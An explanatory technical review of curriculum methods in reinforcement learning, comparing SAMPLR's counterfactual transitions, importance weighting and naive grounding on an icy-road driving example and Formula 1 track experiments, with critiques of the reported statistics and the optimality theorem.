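| 4 of 10 tiles | Beta(5, 21) | 19% |
| 40 of 100 tiles | Beta(41, 75) | 35% |

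The prior counts as much as 16 tiles of experience. After seeing 4 icy tiles in 10, the agent should expect ice on 19% of the tiles ahead, even if the curriculum chose a track with an ice rate of 40%. Under a curriculum that drew ice rates evenly between 0 and 1, an ordinary learner would expect ice on 5/12 of them, or 42%. On a long track, the evidence outweighs the prior, and the fictitious ice becomes almost as common as the real ice.

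This calculation assumes that the car can tell from its history which visited tiles were icy. The algorithm takes the counts from the simulator, but a car that coasts over ice without steering or braking may not detect it. If the car coasted over all ten tiles, the estimate based on its own evidence would stay near 6%, but the algorithm would use 19%. Since the curriculum affects how often this happens, some of the curriculum's bias can still enter the estimate.

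The problem of the limited policy can also arise when the policy has no memory. The network in the driving experiments has no recurrent layer and chooses from the current image, which includes a dashboard with the latest action and return, so it can't count earlier skids. Under the true distribution, the posterior mean averages 6% over all tracks at any point in the drive, but on tracks with 40% ice it averages 19% after ten tiles. A driver with a good memory would learn to expect 19% only after several skids, while one with no memory could end up expecting too much ice everywhere.

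### Icy Formula 1

The ice in these experiments doesn't appear in the image, and it has zero friction, so the car cannot brake or accelerate on it. The agent earns rewards for covering the track and loses a little reward at each time step, so it scores more by going further and faster. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method for 5 million steps on random tracks, then tested them, without further training, on copies of Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives mean returns with standard errors.

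| Ice rate in the test | Domain randomisation | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥ with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

On the true distribution, SAMPLR and naive grounding performed about equally well, and both did better than plain PLR⊥. Their lead over domain randomisation is about one and a half standard errors, which could be chance. SAMPLR's advantage is on very icy tracks, which are too rare to affect the average much.

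Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvement is significant at p < 0.001 for ice rates of 40% and 60%, and at p < 0.05 for 80%. The standard errors in the table don't support such strong claims against every baseline. If the ten agents per method are treated as the independent observations, the comparison with domain randomisation gives p-values of roughly 0.04 at 40% ice, 0.02 at 60% and 0.14 at 80%. SAMPLR's advantage over naive grounding is somewhat clearer, at 2.5 to 3 standard errors for all three rates. SAMPLR probably helps on very icy tracks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain with only ten runs per method.

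The bias in the experiment was also the opposite of the one in the motivating example, where the curriculum shows too much ice and the car becomes too cautious. Plain PLR⊥ showed the agent less ice per tile driven than domain randomisation or naive grounding did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dry tracks are easier and allow higher returns, and that regret grows with returns. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether SAMPLR can correct excessive caution caused by too much ice.

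SAMPLR showed the agent more ice than the other methods did. It computes its scores from fictitious transitions, so a track no longer scores higher just because it is dry, but this doesn't explain why icy tracks scored higher instead. It also means that SAMPLR and PLR⊥ differ in both the transitions they learn from and the tracks they select, and the paper's comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. One could separate the two effects by training an agent with SAMPLR's choice of tracks but real transitions.

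The three methods based on PLR⊥ made half as many policy updates as domain randomisation, because they used half of their episodes only for evaluation. At an equal number of updates, SAMPLR's lead over domain randomisation was larger.

### The optimality theorem

An agent can do well on average and still fail badly on rare levels. If it lost 500 points on the one track in 2,100 with an ice rate above 40%, and played perfectly everywhere else, its average loss would be only 0.24. Jiang and colleagues want a stronger guarantee. Let Ū_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π over the histories that arise on level θ, with the hidden parameters after each history at their true probabilities. A policy π is robustly ε-Bayes-optimal if

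Ū_θ(π) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε

for every level θ that is possible under P̄ and every other policy π′. Ordinary ε-Bayes-optimality requires this only on average over P̄.

Their theorem concerns a policy π* that trains on the levels where its worst-case regret is highest. Let D̂ be the distribution of histories on those levels. If π* is within ε of the best possible true utility over D̂, the theorem says that it is robustly ε-Bayes-optimal. The proof is one line. With π̄ as the best grounded policy, for any level θ,

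Ū_θ(π̄) − Ū_θ(π*) ≤ Ū_D̂(π̄) − Ū_D̂(π*) ≤ ε.

The second inequality is the assumption that π* does well on the levels it trains on. The first means that no level has a larger shortfall than those levels. For this to hold, the teacher must choose levels by their shortfall in *true utility*, measured against a policy that acts on the same limited information as the agent. Ordinary regret is measured against the best policy for the particular level, which can act as though it knew where the ice was.

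The frost sign example shows the difference. The car should drive slowly when the sign is lit and fast when it is dark. If it always drives fast, its ordinary regret is 106 on every icy road, whether the sign is lit or dark. A teacher that maximises ordinary regret could therefore choose only icy roads with a dark sign. Driving fast is the right decision after a dark sign, so the car's shortfall over D̂ is zero and it meets the theorem's condition with ε = 0. But when the sign is lit, its expected return is −2.1, which is 8.1 less than the 6 it could get by driving slowly.

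A further gap in the argument is that Ū_θ evaluates each policy on the histories that policy produces, but D̂ contains only histories from π*. If π* never drives fast, D̂ won't include the situations that a faster policy would have to handle. The inequality then compares the two policies on different sets of histories. The theorem is best read as describing what an ideal teacher would achieve.

### How accurate are practical regret scores?

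SAMPLR's actual teacher uses the positive value loss instead of either kind of regret. This loss is an average of the positive parts of the advantage estimates, which the teacher calculates from fictitious transitions. Suppose the value network is accurate, 2% of roads are icy, and the car drives fast on motorways and slowly on side roads. On a motorway, the fictitious return is usually 10, which is 2.2 above the predicted 7.8, so the average score is about 2.2. On a side road, the return is always 6, as predicted, so the score is zero. The teacher will therefore choose motorways, where the car already behaves optimally, instead of side roads, where it loses 1.8 per trip.

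In his thesis, Jiang acknowledges that the usual estimators can give a positive regret for an optimal agent. He also expects them to underestimate the regret of a weaker agent, because they compare its results with its own past performance. As with PLR⊥, nothing guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium in the theory.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these scores on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser range-finder, using 2,500 levels spread evenly over the range of success rates. On solvable levels, regret falls as the success rate rises, so an accurate score should correlate negatively with success. Instead, the correlation was 0.51 for the positive value loss and 0.61 for a score based on the highest return so far. The curriculum was therefore spending much of its time on levels that the robot had already mastered. They suspect the cause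 is the value network's poor predictions when the robot can see only a small part of its surroundings.

They then tried a perfect score, one minus the success rate, which in these tasks corresponds closely to regret as long as the curriculum uses only solvable levels. The robot was much more robust on its worst levels with this score than with the practical ones. This suggests that minimising true regret is a sound aim and that the approximations are the problem. The same score did poorly when the curriculum could also include impossible levels.

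Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, needs no estimate of regret. It selects levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, and so favours levels that the agent solves about half the time. By default it tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest values, and trains on a mixture of these and new random ones. In single-robot navigation and a standard set of mazes, it did better on worst-case levels than domain randomisation and the existing curricula. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success over the whole distribution.

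The results don't carry over directly to SAMPLR, because Rutherford and colleagues studied deterministic tasks that end in success or failure and did not compute scores from fictitious transitions. Their alternative, p(1 − p), also has a weakness when outcomes depend on chance. A level decided by a hidden coin toss has a success rate p of 50% however good the agent is, so this score would keep selecting it. For tasks with a wider range of rewards, they suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts. On a road with redrawn ice, that variance is 237 for a car that drives fast and zero for one that drives slowly, so this score would have the same flaw as the positive value loss.

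Both kinds of score remain in use. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the positive value loss, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability.

### Errors from later in the episode

A fictitious transition corrects one step, but PPO estimates the advantage of an action from many steps:

A′ₜ = δ′ₜ + γλδ′ₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δ′ₜ₊₂ + …

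The first term is grounded because the algorithm draws the hidden parameters from the true posterior, so the rewards and next states occur with the right frequencies. The second term starts from the *real* next history, which depends on the ice that the curriculum put on the track.

If the value function is exact for the current policy, this causes no bias. The fictitious errors then average to zero at every history, so it doesn't matter which histories the curriculum supplies. The later terms add only noise. If the value function is wrong at some histories, the errors there have a non-zero average, and the curriculum determines how often they enter the sum.

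Suppose the value network assigns a skidding car a value of −10 when its true value is −30, and is accurate everywhere else. The average fictitious error after a skid is then −20. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the values in the driving experiments, a skid at the next step changes the estimated advantage of driving fast by 0.891 × (−20) = −17.8. If driving fast leads to a skid on 2% of real roads but 50% of training roads, the average effect should be −0.36 but is −8.9 in training. An error of that size could reverse a close decision, such as the one on the original ice road, where driving fast is better by only 1.8.

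The bias should shrink as the value network improves. The curriculum helps by supplying many skids that the network can use to correct its estimate. But a network that shares weights between situations may never become accurate everywhere. Its training targets normally include the same sums of errors, so they can also carry the bias.

One way to avoid the problem is to set λ to zero and use only the first term. The update then relies entirely on the network's value for the fictitious next state, and that value may also be wrong. Another way is to continue the fictitious simulation to the end of the episode. For an episode of 100 steps, with a separate simulation from each step, this would take 5,050 simulated steps instead of 100. Off-Belief Learning simulates the player's move and the partner's reply, then adds the value of the fictitious state that follows, so no errors from later real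 states enter the target. Such errors can enter SAMPLR's target because it combines fictitious transitions with PPO's longer sums. The driving experiments don't measure how much difference that makes.

### Requirements and costs

SAMPLR needs a simulator that the algorithm can set to any given state. Many simulators allow this, but a physical robot doesn't. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment when no such simulator is available, but leave this for future work.

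SAMPLR also needs the true distribution P̄ of the hidden parameters, or a good estimate of it. As with naive grounding, a wrong estimate leads to a policy optimised for the wrong distribution. Naive grounding needs only samples from P̄, but SAMPLR needs the probabilities themselves, or a model that reproduces the posterior, because it must update them after every observation.

Computing the posterior is often the hardest part. In the driving task, it takes only two counts and a standard formula, but if friction varied gradually along the road, or the ice formed in connected patches, the algorithm would have to consider a huge number of possible road conditions. Jiang and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the hidden parameters from the history. In this network's training data, the hidden parameters would need to occur as often as they do in the true environment distribution.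 If half of the training roads were icy, the network would learn that half of all roads are icy, and the fictitious transitions would reproduce the curriculum's bias. Dividing the predicted odds of ice by 49 would correct this, because the curriculum has multiplied the prior odds by 49.

Training the belief network on levels from P̄ avoids that correction but can introduce a new covariate shift, because the network would see few very icy tracks in training while the curriculum would keep requiring predictions on them. Off-Belief Learning has a similar weakness. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that Off-Belief Learning's belief model suffers from covariate shift, and proposes a way to make the model more accurate.

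The SAMPLR experiments use exact beliefs so that errors in a learned belief don't affect the results. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applies Off-Belief Learning to communication between agents, does the same. This is a sensible way to test the principle, but it leaves open how well SAMPLR would work with a learned belief, which most realistic problems would require.

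Finally, every training step requires an extra simulated step. In the driving experiments, a run took about 42 hours with SAMPLR and 24 hours with each of the other methods. The slowdown would be smaller in tasks where updating the network takes most of the time, and larger where the simulator is slow or the posterior is hard to compute.

### Other uses of counterfactual data

Several other methods train on events that didn't happen, but they change different things. Counterfactually guided policy search uses a complete episode to infer the hidden causes of what happened, then simulates how a different policy would have fared under the same causes. After a skid, it might work out what would have happened on the same icy road if the car had braked earlier. SAMPLR keeps the history and the action, and resamples whether the road is icy. It uses only what the agent has observed so far, whereas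 counterfactually guided policy search can use the whole episode. Inferring the causes of training episodes doesn't remove a curriculum's bias, because if half of the training roads are icy, about half of the reconstructed ones will be too.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA) creates new transitions by recombining parts of old ones that don't affect each other. If a robot arm moves a block while a ball rolls across the far side of the table, CoDA can combine the arm's movement from one recording with the ball's movement from another. MoCoDA adds a learned model of how the parts behave and lets the designer choose which combinations to generate. Both methods aim to get more varied experience from limited data, but they don't draw hidden parameters from their true posterior, so they could generate large amounts of data in which ice is still far too common.

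No independent replication or direct successor of SAMPLR appears to have been published by October 2026, although one may exist. The quadruped benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues includes PLR⊥ and Sampling for Learnability among its fourteen curricula, but not SAMPLR. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* discusses the shift that curricula cause, but studies how it affects the stability of learning, not whether the final policy suits the true distribution. The evidence for fictitious transitions in curriculum learning therefore comes mainly from one driving task with an exact belief.

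## Importance weighting and counterfactual transitions on the same problem

No published experiment appears to compare importance weighting directly with counterfactual transitions. Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR against domain randomisation, plain PLR⊥ and naive grounding. They mention weighting only briefly, saying that methods such as OFFER use it to maximise expected return in a single environment setting, while SAMPLR aims for robust policies across all settings. That description understates OFFER's scope, since the landscape in its mountain car experiment is different in 1% of episodes. The comparison below therefore rests on the definitions of the two methods, applied to a slightly longer version of the ice road.

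### A second decision on the ice road

As before, driving slowly gives a return of 6, driving fast on a dry road gives 10, and 2% of real roads are icy. But a car that drives fast onto ice now starts to skid and must either brake, which gives a return of −100 for the trip, or steer, which gives −20. On real roads, driving fast has an expected return of 7.8 if the car brakes in skids and 9.4 if it steers.

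Suppose the curriculum makes half of the training roads icy. The table shows what the learner gets from 1,000 episodes in which the car drives fast.

| Method | Real skids to recover from | Weight of each | Total weight | Skids in the update of the speed choice | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the true distribution | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Importance weighting | 500 | 0.04 | 20 | 500 | 0.04 |
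| Counterfactual transitions | 500 | 1 | 500 | 20 | 1 |

With counterfactual transitions, the belief puts the chance of ice at 2% when the car picks its speed, so only about 20 of the 1,000 fictitious outcomes are skids. The real trips continue on the curriculum's roads, where 500 cars skid. A skid proves that the road is icy, so the fictitious road is then icy too, and training gives the recovery full weight.

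Both methods learn to steer from 500 examples, so the direction of the update is about equally reliable. The number of skids per 1,000 episodes varies by about 3% with both, compared with 22% under true sampling. But the average push towards steering is 25 times as strong with counterfactual transitions as with importance weighting. An optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately would remove most of this difference, as long as some of the network's weights matter only in skids.

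Importance weighting works better for the speed choice. If the car brakes in skids and the value network is accurate, the variance is 19 with weights and 237 with fictitious outcomes. In a batch of 50 fast episodes, there is a 36% chance that no fictitious outcome is a skid, and the update then gives the car no reason to slow down. When a fictitious skid occurs, its value comes from a network that has trained on hundreds of real skids, so it should be more accurate than under true sampling.

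The extra push towards steering can also affect the choice of speed. Suppose 5% of real roads are icy and the car initially brakes in almost every skid. Driving fast is then worth about 4.5, so a correctly grounded learner begins to slow down. But a car that drives slowly never skids, so it may never discover steering, which would make driving fast worth 8.5. With half the training roads icy, counterfactual transitions push ten times as hard towards steering as true sampling or importance weighting does, so the car is more likely to learn to steer before it settles on driving slowly.

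### When one setting has to serve both kinds of road

If the policy can respond to each history separately, both methods have the same optimum, which is to drive fast and steer in skids. A more limited policy has to trade off performance between histories, and the two methods then lead to different trade-offs.

Suppose the car always drives fast, and its steering has one fixed sensitivity. The gentle setting earns 10 on dry roads and −100 in a skid, and the sharp setting earns 7 and −20. On real roads, the gentle setting averages 7.8 and the sharp one 6.46. Importance weighting reproduces these averages, so the learner chooses the gentle setting.

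With counterfactual transitions, half of the histories in which the setting matters are skids. The sharp setting gains 80 after a skid and loses 3 on a dry road, for an average gain of 38.5, so the learner chooses it. That choice earns 1.34 less per trip in deployment. Some designers would accept that loss in exchange for better handling on ice, but here the choice results from the proportion of ice in the curriculum rather than from a designer's judgement. Of the two methods, only importance weighting keeps the original objective, expected return on real roads.

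There is a close parallel in off-policy learning, where an agent learns about one policy from data that another policy collected. Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, distinguish two objectives:

J₀ = Σ d₀(s) v(s)  and  J_exc = Σ d_μ(s) v(s)

Here v(s) is the value of the policy being learned, d₀ gives the frequencies of starting states, and d_μ gives the frequencies of states in the collected data. The second objective resembles Ū_D because the data collection determines how much each situation counts.

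Graves and colleagues also study older algorithms that leave out part of the gradient, which in some cases amounts to weighting the states differently. They prove that these algorithms converge to the wrong solution in a problem with three states, two of which look the same to the policy. With enough capacity, the omission makes no difference. These results concern policies rather than curricula, so they support the argument about limited capacity only by analogy.

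They also multiply each state's weight by an "interest", which the designer sets. Setting the interest to d₀(s)/d_μ(s) turns the second objective into the first. The same idea would work for fictitious transitions. Each update's interest could be the probability of its history on real roads divided by its probability in training, with the same policy in both. In the ice road example, this ratio is 0.04 after a skid and 1.96 on a dry road. The learner would go back to the gentle setting, but the total weight of the 500 recoveries would fall to 20 again. Interests between 1 and this ratio would let the designer explicitly control the compromise.

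An adaptive curriculum changes the mix of levels as the agent learns. If each episode has the correct importance weight, the expected objective stays fixed through these changes, but with counterfactual transitions, the objective for a limited policy shifts with the mix.

### The methods side by side

The table adds naive grounding as a third method. All three depend on P̄ and will give wrong results if the estimate of it is inaccurate enough.

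| | Importance weighting | Counterfactual transitions | Naive grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of P̄ | The probability of each training level, relative to its probability under the curriculum | The probabilities of the hidden parameters after any history | Samples of the hidden parameters, given the visible ones |
| Simulator access | Control over the level at the start, with known probabilities | The ability to set any state in mid-episode | Control over the hidden parameters at the start |
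| Bias | None in the expected gradient, with exact weights and accurate values | None in one-step updates, with an exact belief and accurate values; the curriculum still sets the frequencies of histories | None from the hidden parameters if the history reveals the rest; the curriculum still sets the frequencies of visible features |
| Variance | Low if the curriculum over-samples what matters, very high if it under-samples it | The hidden event stays rare in the update before it, but examples of what follows are plentiful | Both the hidden event and what follows it stay rare |
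| Growth with the horizon | None for a single draw per episode, exponential for many independent draws | No product of weights, but value errors at later steps can add bias | No product of weights |
| Extra computation | Very little | An extra simulated step for every real one, plus the belief | Very little |
| Finite level buffer | No exact weight for continuous parameters; weighting by group is possible | Redraws the unseen hidden parameters at every step | Must redraw the hidden parameters at every replay |
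| Missing support | Cannot restore it | Restores a hidden event in the update before it, but gives no practice at what follows | Restores hidden events fully, at their true rate |

None of the methods can restore a missing visible feature, such as hairpin bends, because the two that redraw parameters redraw only the hidden ones.

The ice road example can be used to check the last row for a hidden event. If every training road is dry, importance weighting has no icy trips to weight, so the estimated value of driving fast is 9.8. With counterfactual transitions, 2% of fictitious outcomes are still skids, but no real trip includes one. The car therefore gets no practice at recovering, and the value network has to extrapolate the return after a skid. If its estimate is 0, the estimated value of driving fast is again 9.8. Naive grounding puts ice back on 2% of the real training roads, so the car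 gets some practice.

Counterfactual transitions also help when the buffer is small. Importance weights don't stop a network from memorising where the ice is on tracks that it replays often. With counterfactual transitions, the ice ahead is different in every update, so a memorised layout doesn't help to predict the next outcome. The track stays the same, so the network can still memorise its bends.

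On long roads, a designer can shorten the product of weights by weighting each reward only for the tiles the car has already reached, since later tiles cannot have affected that reward. If each tile has a 2% chance of ice in deployment and 50% in training, the mean squared weight is about 690 after ten tiles. After all 50 tiles, it is still 1.5 × 10¹⁴, so this method mainly helps with decisions whose consequences arrive soon.

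*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) analyses this kind of weighting for data from a different policy. It shows that, under mild assumptions, the variance of whole-episode weighting grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Weighting step by step, or by how often the current state and action occur under each policy, can sometimes reduce this to quadratic growth, but neither is certain to help. In one of the paper's two-step examples, whole-episode weighting has a variance of 0.12 and step-by-step weighting has 0.24, because of the covariance between the weighted rewards at the two steps.

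### Which method suits which problem

In the fruit game, where the hidden parameter affects only the final reward, naive grounding matches counterfactual transitions without needing a belief model or a second simulator. Neither outcome is rare in that game, so there is also little need to over-sample either.

Importance weighting becomes more attractive when the final event is rare and carries a very large penalty. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a tiger is behind the left of two doors 99% of the time and behind the right door otherwise. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10, but opening the right door when the tiger is there gives a penalty of 10,000. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, which gives the correct answer 85% of the time.

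After one listen that points to the left, the tiger still has a 0.18% chance of being on the right, so opening the right door loses 7.8 on average. An ordinary planner might estimate this value by simulating 500 situations drawn at the true rate, but there is a 41% chance that none of them would have the tiger on the right, and the door would look safe. Luo and colleagues instead drew the dangerous case 60% of the time and weighted the results. Their planner earned an average of 3.7, compared with −2.2 for the same planner without importance sampling. It was close to optimal with 32 simulated situations, while the ordinary planner did not reach that level with 500.

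The benefit was similar in a mine-clearing task, where the average return rose from −11.1 to −3.5. In a rock-collecting task with no rare disasters, the method made almost no difference. These planners choose each action by running simulations as they go, so the experiments don't involve training a policy. However, the same sampling problem arises when a learner estimates the value of an action.

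Counterfactual transitions are the better choice for a long road with many hidden tiles, because practice on ice is valuable there and whole-level weights are unusable unless the curriculum controls only the overall ice rate. If the designers care only about average performance, naive grounding may be enough, as it was in the icy driving experiments.

Exact fictitious transitions are impossible with a real car, because nobody can reset it in mid-skid. Importance weighting doesn't need resets. If a crew ices the test track before half of the runs and records that probability, the usual weights apply. Naive grounding would require the crew to ice the track for only 2% of the runs, which would give the car very little practice on ice.

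The alternative is to learn a model of the environment and simulate the fictitious steps in it. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a related model that takes an observed episode and predicts how it would have gone with different actions and the same luck. They use the predicted returns as baselines to separate the effect of an action from that of chance, and prove conditions under which this adds no bias and reduces variance. In settings where the environment's own changes are harder to predict than the effects of actions, their models were easier to learn than ordinary world models and led to better policies.

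Kim and colleagues' method changes the action but keeps the recorded chance events, such as ice, so it doesn't correct how often roads are icy in the data. SAMPLR instead redraws those events and keeps the action. For a car that brakes in skids, driving fast instead of slowly loses 106 on an icy road and gains 4 on a dry one. If half of the recorded roads are icy, the average is a loss of 51, and the car wrongly slows down. With importance weights, the average is a gain of 1.8, which is correct for real roads. Importance weighting and Kim and colleagues' method could therefore be useful together on a system that nobody can reset.

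If the car can see the ice, no correction is necessary as long as the network has enough capacity. Counterfactual transitions would change nothing because the belief would give the real road a probability of 1, and naive grounding would change nothing because there is nothing hidden to redraw. Importance weighting would still change how much each road condition counts when a limited policy has to compromise between them, which is a reason to use it if capacity is the problem. With a flexible policy, it would mostly reduce the influence of the extra practice that the curriculum was meant to provide.

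### Weighting only the fictitious step

The strengths of the two methods suggest combining them. The curriculum would supply real skids, as in SAMPLR, but the algorithm would also over-sample ice in the fictitious step and weight that step to compensate. No published curriculum method appears to do this, so what follows is an inference from the definitions.

Let h be the hidden parameters that affect the next step. SAMPLR draws h from the true posterior P̄(h | τ). The combined method draws it from a proposal q(h | τ) and computes

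w = P̄(h | τ) / q(h | τ)

δ = w (r′ + γV(s′) − V(s))

where r′ and s′ are the fictitious reward and next state. The agent chooses its action without seeing h, so the draw from q doesn't affect the choice. Averaging over q cancels the denominator of w and leaves the posterior average, exactly as in SAMPLR. The proposal must give positive probability to everything that the posterior allows.

After the update, the algorithm discards the fictitious outcome. The next update starts from the real history, draws h again and uses a new weight, so the algorithm never multiplies weights from different steps. The curriculum's choice of road needs no weight, because it affects which histories occur but not the average outcome after each one.

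On the two-step road, suppose q sets the probability of fictitious ice to 50%, the same as the curriculum's probability of real ice. From 1,000 fast episodes, the learner gets 500 recoveries at full weight. Its update of the speed choice also includes about 500 fictitious skids, each with a weight of 0.04. For a car that brakes in skids, the variance of that update falls from 237 to 19. With only two possible outcomes and an accurate value network, 50% is always the best rate, because the rare outcome's larger error exactly offsets its lower probability.

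On the 50-tile road, the proposal should change only the ice the car is about to reach. If q made half of the remaining tiles icy, the weight would again be a product of up to 50 ratios, most of them for tiles that cannot affect the next step. With one tile per step and a true ice rate of 2%, the mean squared weight is 1.92. It rises to 7.1 if the car crosses three tiles between decisions, which is still manageable.

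Parts of this method have precedents. Luo and colleagues also draw the hidden state from a proposal instead of the belief. But their planner weights whole simulated futures, and their error bound contains the largest one-step ratio raised to the power of the planning depth. If the largest ratio is 1.96, that factor is about 840 at a depth of ten. The combined method avoids this factor by simulating a single step and using the value network to estimate the rest. If the fictitious simulation ran for more steps, with a new draw from the proposal at each one, the ratios would multiply again.

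The rare-event algorithm of Frank and colleagues is closer in form. When the value function is a table and λ is zero, each update uses the weight for one step. *FIRE* (2022) extends this approach to learning a policy. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and favours the best ones, to decide where to run and back up computing services when servers may fail. It simulates failures more often than they occur in reality and corrects for this with the ratio of true to simulated probabilities. Neither method draws hidden parameters from a belief, so they are precedents for the one-step weight but not for the whole combination.

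Frank and colleagues also show that a one-step weight is not always enough. When states share features, their algorithm adds a running product of all the weights so far, because the extra rare events change how often each feature appears. They warn that this product can cause high variance, and drop it when normal and rare-event states have separate features. The combined method has the same limitation, because its one-step weight corrects the outcome after each history but not how often each history occurs. A car with a single steering sensitivity would therefore still learn the sharp setting.

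The combination also keeps all the requirements of SAMPLR. With only two possible outcomes, it may be simpler to simulate both and average them with weights of 0.98 and 0.02. This removes the noise from sampling the hidden parameter but requires one more simulated step. Sampling from a proposal is more useful when the hidden parameter has many possible values, such as a continuous range of friction.
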